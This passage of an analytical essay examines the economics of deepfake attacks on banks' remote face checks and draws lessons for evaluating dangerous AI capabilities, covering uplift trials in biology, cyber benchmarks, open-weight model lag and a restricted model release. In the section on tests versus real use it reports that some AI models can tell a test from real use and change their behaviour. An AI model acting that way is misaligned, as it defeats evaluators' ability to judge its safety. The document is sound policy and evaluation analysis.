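Florêncio and Herley write that an attack may not pay because too few attempts succeed, the average target is worth too little, other criminals get there first, a different attack pays better, or the bank catches the fraud afterwards. Their formula for the attacker's profit includes a separate probability that the service provider, here the bank, saves the victim. They suggest that a bank might gain more from improving its ability to catch fraud than from helping customers avoid attacks, because catching fraud protects careful and careless customers alike.

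The theory fits remote face checks less well than it fits passwords. Florêncio and Herley wrote about consumers, who are numerous and careless in different ways. Banks are far fewer, and many buy their face checks from the same vendors. A criminal can find out with little effort whether one bank's check is weak, then use the same method there again. The ABN AMRO defendant opened 46 or 47 accounts at one bank, so he didn't have to fail a million times for each success. A weak bank also can't rely on stronger banks to make the attack unprofitable, because a criminal who has found the weak one can ignore the others.

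Each false application needs an identity, and usually a document and a face that match it. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with spam. An attack that needs work on each target is not scalable, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that it is profitable only if the attacker can pick out targets of above-average value.

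Face-check fraud seems to lie between the two. An attacker can generate another image cheaply but may have to spend more to find another usable identity. Group-IB traced 8,065 attempts to only 88 devices, so some attackers had clearly automated or at least streamlined the work. Nobody has published what those attempts cost or how many led to a loan, so we can't calculate whether the attackers made a profit.

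### Cheaper routes to the same money

Even a profitable attack may go unused if something else pays better. Florêncio and Herley discuss a published way to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards. Criminals had little reason to use it, because shops in Europe also accepted American cards that lacked the protection.

Displacement occurs when criminals switch methods because a defence or a change in cost has made another method more attractive. Suppose the gang in the earlier example makes $8 per attempt with a fake face but could make $12 for the same effort by renting a real person's account. It will rent accounts, and the bank will see few deepfakes. If police then make renting riskier and its profit falls to $5, the gang will switch to fake faces. Deepfake fraud will rise sharply, even though neither the images nor the face checks have changed.

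Criminals do use these other routes. In the third Hong Kong case, far more money passed through accounts belonging to real people than the group sought through its false ones. A liveness detector can't stop this, because the account holder is a live person with a genuine document. It also can't stop scams like the one against Arup, in which the criminals deceived an employee rather than defeating a face check.

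Criminals may also trick customers into scanning their own faces. Huỳnh (2026), in *Người dân thường xuyên xác thực khuôn mặt trên điện thoại*, reports a Vietnamese police warning that people who offer free gifts in return for a face scan may be trying to take over bank accounts. If the victim is unknowingly completing a real bank check, the detector will correctly detect a live face. Viet Nam News' *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026) describes another source of accounts. According to the central bank, people had opened some accounts with outdated or falsified documents, and criminals had exploited others.

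These reports show that the alternatives exist, but not that better face checks pushed criminals towards them. Measuring displacement would require comparing banks that strengthened their checks with similar banks that didn't, and counting rented accounts and deceived customers at both, before and after the change. No public study seems to have done this. Displacement would affect estimates of benefit as well as harm. If a bank cuts its deepfake losses by $1 million but its customers lose an extra $800,000 to scams, fraud has fallen by only $200,000.

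### What happens when both sides spend more

The analysis so far holds the defence fixed while the attacker's costs change. In reality both sides keep investing, and it isn't obvious which benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the side that benefits can change as investment grows.

One of their models concerns unknown flaws in software. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

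usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender benefits, because it has found most of the flaws an attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

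They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. At low investment, the defence must leave gaps the attacker can exploit. A defender who fully covers one point must be able to stop attacks there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Finally, the attacker's overall success must depend on success at individual points.

Liveness detection clearly meets the first condition. Li and colleagues found services that stopped nearly all replays but let most deepfakes through. The second condition holds for some attacks, such as the printed photographs and screens that four algorithms in NIST's test caught every time. It is doubtful for others, such as NIST's type 4 attacks, because a detector strict enough to stop them would reject too many genuine customers.

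The main question is whether defenders can ever cover every point of attack. In the model, the number of flaws is fixed, but new image generators and new phones may add ways to fool a face check. If new ways appear as fast as vendors deal with the old ones, defenders will never cover them all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence may be a case in which more investment keeps helping the attacker. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time. On average, one missile in 10 gets through, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the damage. Interceptors may also get in each other's way before there are enough of them to stop every missile.

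If a bank processes more applications with the same detector, successful attacks rise in proportion to attempts, however many servers it buys. A vendor that learns to detect a whole class of attack does better, because it can send the improvement to every client at little extra cost, though attackers can also copy their software cheaply.

The public record is not enough to tell whether successful attacks on face checks have peaked. Vendors report growth in detected attempts, but the model is about successful ones. Nobody knows how much criminals spend on these attacks, or how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered. The model explains how a few bad years could come before a better period, but it can't predict when either would occur.

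### How the economics can excuse inaction

Waiting would be risky for a bank, because an attack that loses money today may quickly become profitable.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will make many neglected cyberattacks worthwhile. In their simple model, an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Cheap automation can raise the number of victims and lower the development cost. In one of their tests, a small model found sensitive information in emails more precisely than GPT-4 had at launch, at a hundredth of the price. They also point out that criminals can tolerate unreliable tools, because if the model's mistakes make 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

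If the cost in the invented example fell a hundredfold, from $2 to $0.02, the gang would break even at a pass rate of 0.02%. A laboratory would need about 15,000 independent failures to rule out a profit. But AI can reduce only part of the cost. If $1.90 of the $2 goes on stolen identities and phones and $0.10 on images, making the images a hundred times cheaper saves less than ten cents. A forecaster would need to know how these costs divide up, and there are no good public figures.

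Packaged tools can also make an attack profitable for many criminals at once. Suppose a tool costs $40,000 to develop and then earns $8 per attempt. One gang would have to make 5,000 attempts to recover the money, and might not have enough stolen identities. If the developer sells the tool to 100 gangs for $400 each, every gang recovers its money after 50 attempts. Herley thought that people who sell infrastructure to other criminals probably capture much of the value in cybercrime. A seller could therefore profit even if most buyers lost money, and unprofitable attacks could continue as long as there were new buyers.

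Judgements that an attack is unprofitable can also become outdated. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley doubted that criminals could profitably use stolen social media passwords to get into bank accounts at scale. In their illustrative figures, 1,000 stolen passwords gave only a one in ten chance of getting into a single bank account. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues cited credential stuffing, in which attackers try leaked usernames and passwords on other accounts, as a standard example of a broad attack. The earlier argument was specifically about banks, so this doesn't quite refute it, but a company that took it as general reassurance about reused passwords would have been badly prepared.

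Herley accepts that defenders will sometimes neglect the wrong attacks. He recommends adding defences once criminals are clearly profiting from an attack, and admits that such judgements must to some degree be retroactive. Waiting is reasonable when victims notice the crime and complain, but false accounts can go unnoticed for months. ABN AMRO found its own only because one application was careless. A bank that waits for clear evidence of profit may not act until a fraudster makes a similar mistake.

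## What the record implies for evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

If a bank reacts too late to fake faces, it loses some money and can then fix its checks. AI developers and governments worry about models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus. The first case might kill many people, so developers and governments try to estimate misuse uplift before anyone has caused harm.

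### Three ways to estimate uplift

The cheapest method is an automated test, in which a model attempts tasks that software can mark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds that the institute uses. The first is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. The second is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Institutes can repeat such tests for each new model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published joint results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, including a test of whether it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

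In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed test doesn't allow, but two specialists may reach different verdicts. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and moved from probing models by chat to simulating whole attacks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

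A controlled trial measures uplift directly, because researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare the results. The other two methods do not measure it directly, because they do not show what a person could have done without the model.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers, which would normally block some dangerous requests, were off.

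For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which participants had used an AI model.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
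| Completed the cell culture task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome, but so few people succeeded that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

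Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

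A second trial, on computer-based biology tasks, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

The results of the two trials are compatible. A model can answer a written question about a procedure, but the novice still has to carry it out, notice when the cells look unhealthy and recognise when the model is wrong. As in the loss equation for bank fraud, a large improvement in one factor may barely change the final result if another factor stays close to zero.

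### When tests and real use disagree

More than a hundred experts prepared the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with support from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report concluded that current evaluation methods often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the OECD article *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says it also warned that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour.

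A liveness detector can't distinguish a laboratory test from ordinary use, but its vendor can, and may choose a threshold that suits the test. Some AI models may themselves behave differently when tested, so a good result could mean either that the model is safe or that it detected the test.

Tests can overstate or understate the risk in actual use, so an evaluator can't correct for the error by discounting every result by the same amount. In biology, written tests seem to overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. In finance, tests with replayed video greatly understated how easily other attacks could get past liveness checks.

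### Testing what the standard leaves out

One vendor whose checks Li and colleagues defeated had passed an ISO/IEC test that didn't cover injection, and tests of AI models have similar gaps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. AISI's July results came from simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they may overstate how far a model would get against a well-run company.

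A developer could reserve part of each evaluation for testers who choose their own line of attack. This would help find attacks that combine several flaws, which a test that rates each flaw separately would miss. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that one recent model could join several minor flaws into a serious attack. Open-ended testing makes it harder to compare models, though, so it would have to supplement the fixed tests.

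### Costs and denominators

Evaluators should measure cost as well as success, since a gang can profit or lose money at the same success rate. AISI publishes costs, which can differ widely between models with equal success rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved some tasks every time, but Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures use advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

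A weaker model can cost an attacker less per success. Suppose one model succeeds in 1 of 50 attempts at $10 each, and another in 1 of 500 at $0.50 each. The second succeeds a tenth as often, but each success costs an average of $250 instead of $500. This comparison holds only if failed attempts have no other drawback, such as alerting the defender.

The most useful number for a forecaster is often the cost per success. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that a freely downloadable model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

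Evaluators should also publish denominators, because Group-IB's and iProov's fraud figures were so hard to interpret without them. In AI evaluations, readers most easily overlook the number of attempts. Some developers count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12.

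Both 10% and 72% correctly describe this model. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who gets one chance. Unless the developer also reports the number of attempts, readers can't tell which figure it has published.

### Incidents and forecasts

ABN AMRO found its false accounts by luck, and Hong Kong police don't count identity thefts by method. Nobody can use records like these to check whether a capability evaluation predicted actual misuse.

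Records of AI misuse may get worse. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and ban users. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run them. AISI points out that people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Evidence of misuse would then have to come from victims, police and companies that investigate attacks.

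A useful incident report would include failed attempts, the evidence that the attacker used AI, and an estimate of what the attacker could have done without it. Governments should also start collecting reports before a type of attack becomes common, so that later counts have a baseline, which FinCEN's deepfake reports lack.

Forecasts need the same care. The biology trial's forecast was much better than Gartner's loosely worded prediction about face checks. Before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

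The forecasts implied that about 9 people would succeed without models and 21 with them, but the actual numbers were 5 and 4. The forecast for the internet group was somewhat high, though a miss of that size could easily be chance. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model, and they probably overestimated the uplift too. They expected models to multiply success by 2.25, which the trial can't quite rule out because its confidence interval reaches 2.6. Hardly any of the fraud forecasts were precise enough to distinguish between errors in this way.

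### The adaptation buffer

Even a perfect evaluation is useful only if defenders have time to act on it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It lasts from when a capability first appears in the most advanced models until it is widely available. During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

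The idea depends on the difference between training the most advanced model and reaching a fixed level of capability. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can identify the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. If the worrying level is "can help a novice make a known virus", more and more people will be able to reach it. Toner argues that a permanent attempt to stop them would become both more intrusive and less effective.

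Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users. She accepts that such measures can buy time, and wants defenders to use that time for work such as securing infrastructure better, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread.

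In Toner's account, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and evaluators can lengthen it by recognising earlier that a capability is coming. The quality of evaluations matters most for the second. In 2025 she thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of meaningful help. The trial of models from that summer found no significant effect on the main outcome. This shows how uncertain the starting date can be, but not that she was wrong, because a buffer is supposed to begin before the danger arrives.

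The buffer differs from defender lead time, because criminals may ignore a capability for years after it becomes widely available, and a few may get it before then.

### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the score of the current best open-weight model on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

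In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag further behind closed ones. Writing for Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). AISI's July estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Both estimates came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this model matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, a lag of about five months.

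| Source | Capability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Simulated cyberattacks | December 2026 | about 5 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different general index from Raschka's and found an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, as they can on public collections of fake faces, so the private results may be more accurate.

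The buffer can be longer than these lags, because a company may have a capability in private long before it releases a model. That extra time helps outside defenders only if the company warns them. The buffer can also be longer because an open-weight model may need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models that fit on consumer graphics chips took up to a year to match the leading ones.

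A buffer of three to seven months is very short by the standards of finance. CEN took two to three years to publish an injection standard, even counting from the 2022 tests. A vendor could distribute a software update within that buffer, but a standards committee would barely have started work.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. It limited access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give these defenders a head start in securing their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as differential access for a few major technology companies.

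On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a nine-week head start. Open weights that matched Mythos 5, the June model, arrived on 4 November, about seven months after the April announcement. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so seven months is a reasonable estimate of the whole buffer, at least for the skills that AISI's ranges measure.

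Epoch AI's review, published two days after the June release, found that the danger had been real for exploiting known flaws, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

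The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If people spend three times as much looking for flaws, they may find three times as many even with the old model. As with deepfake counts, more searching can lead to more detections, and these figures are not adjusted for the money spent.

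Curl, a heavily tested piece of software, is a harder test because its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, however, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. The two judgments may differ partly because of how thoroughly each codebase had already been searched.

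Mythos Preview may also have made finding flaws easier. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the model found more flaws than earlier models did, with less detailed instructions. That greater ease would count as uplift, but a benchmark on which experts write the instructions could miss it.

It is harder to establish whether the restriction was worthwhile. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in freely available models had already made the debate irrelevant. AISI's measurements suggest this was premature, since the best open-weight model it tested that summer was comparable with closed models from November and February. Still, the restriction could have delayed access to comparable capabilities only by months.

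After someone finds a flaw, the software maker still has to fix it and users have to install the fix. The Firefox result shows that a published fix can help attackers before users install it. A nine-week head start is therefore worth less to a company that takes eight weeks to update its computers than to one that takes a day. A fair assessment would compare the organisations in the programme with similar ones outside it on how many flaws each had fixed by June and how many successful attacks each suffered later.

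### Rare and irreversible attacks

Finance is arguably a good place to test evaluation methods because banks receive huge numbers of applications and can learn within months whether a laboratory result held in practice. If a method predicts badly there, nobody should trust it more for a kind of attack that has never happened. Many of the mistakes in the fraud record were not specific to finance. An analyst of biological risks can just as easily test the wrong attack, leave out the number of attempts, or make a forecast that no evidence could refute.

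The opposing view is that experience with fraud leads people to the wrong instincts about dangerous capabilities. The fraud record is reassuring largely because criminals abandon attacks that don't pay, but someone who wants to kill people doesn't need to make a profit. Banks can also freeze accounts and sometimes recover the money, whereas nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Toner stresses that a single attack of this kind could be catastrophic.

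Incident data are also far less informative about rare events. If fake applications at a bank double from 1,000 a month to 2,000, the bank can see it almost at once. If the yearly chance of a biological attack doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, there will most likely be no attack for decades at either rate. Even 20 years without an attack is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 14%, by the calculation used earlier for laboratory tests with no successes. That calculation also assumes a constant risk, and a new AI model might change the risk.

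Finance could also make people too pessimistic, because an attack on a face check is almost entirely digital and a criminal with a working method can repeat it with little skill. In the biology trial, nearly all the novices failed even though they had capable models without the usual safeguards. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cyber tasks. SaferAI also found that the model refused none of the dangerous tasks.

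The lessons about measurement therefore carry over, but the rule for when to act does not. Herley's advice to add defences once criminals are clearly profiting is sensible for many kinds of fraud. A defence that costs $1 million and would prevent a $5 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 20%, and a bank can reasonably wait for evidence of that. A defence that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worth buying if the chance is above 0.1%, and no incident record could show whether the chance is that high. The decision would have to rest on evaluations, including some that later turn out to have been false alarms.

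False alarms do harm here too, because the same models help people develop vaccines and repair software. A government that restricted every model with a high score on a written biology test would be like a bank that turns away thousands of honest customers to stop a few more attacks. Cybersecurity falls between bank fraud and biology. Attacks are common enough for defenders to learn from them, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid can do harm that compensation cannot undo.
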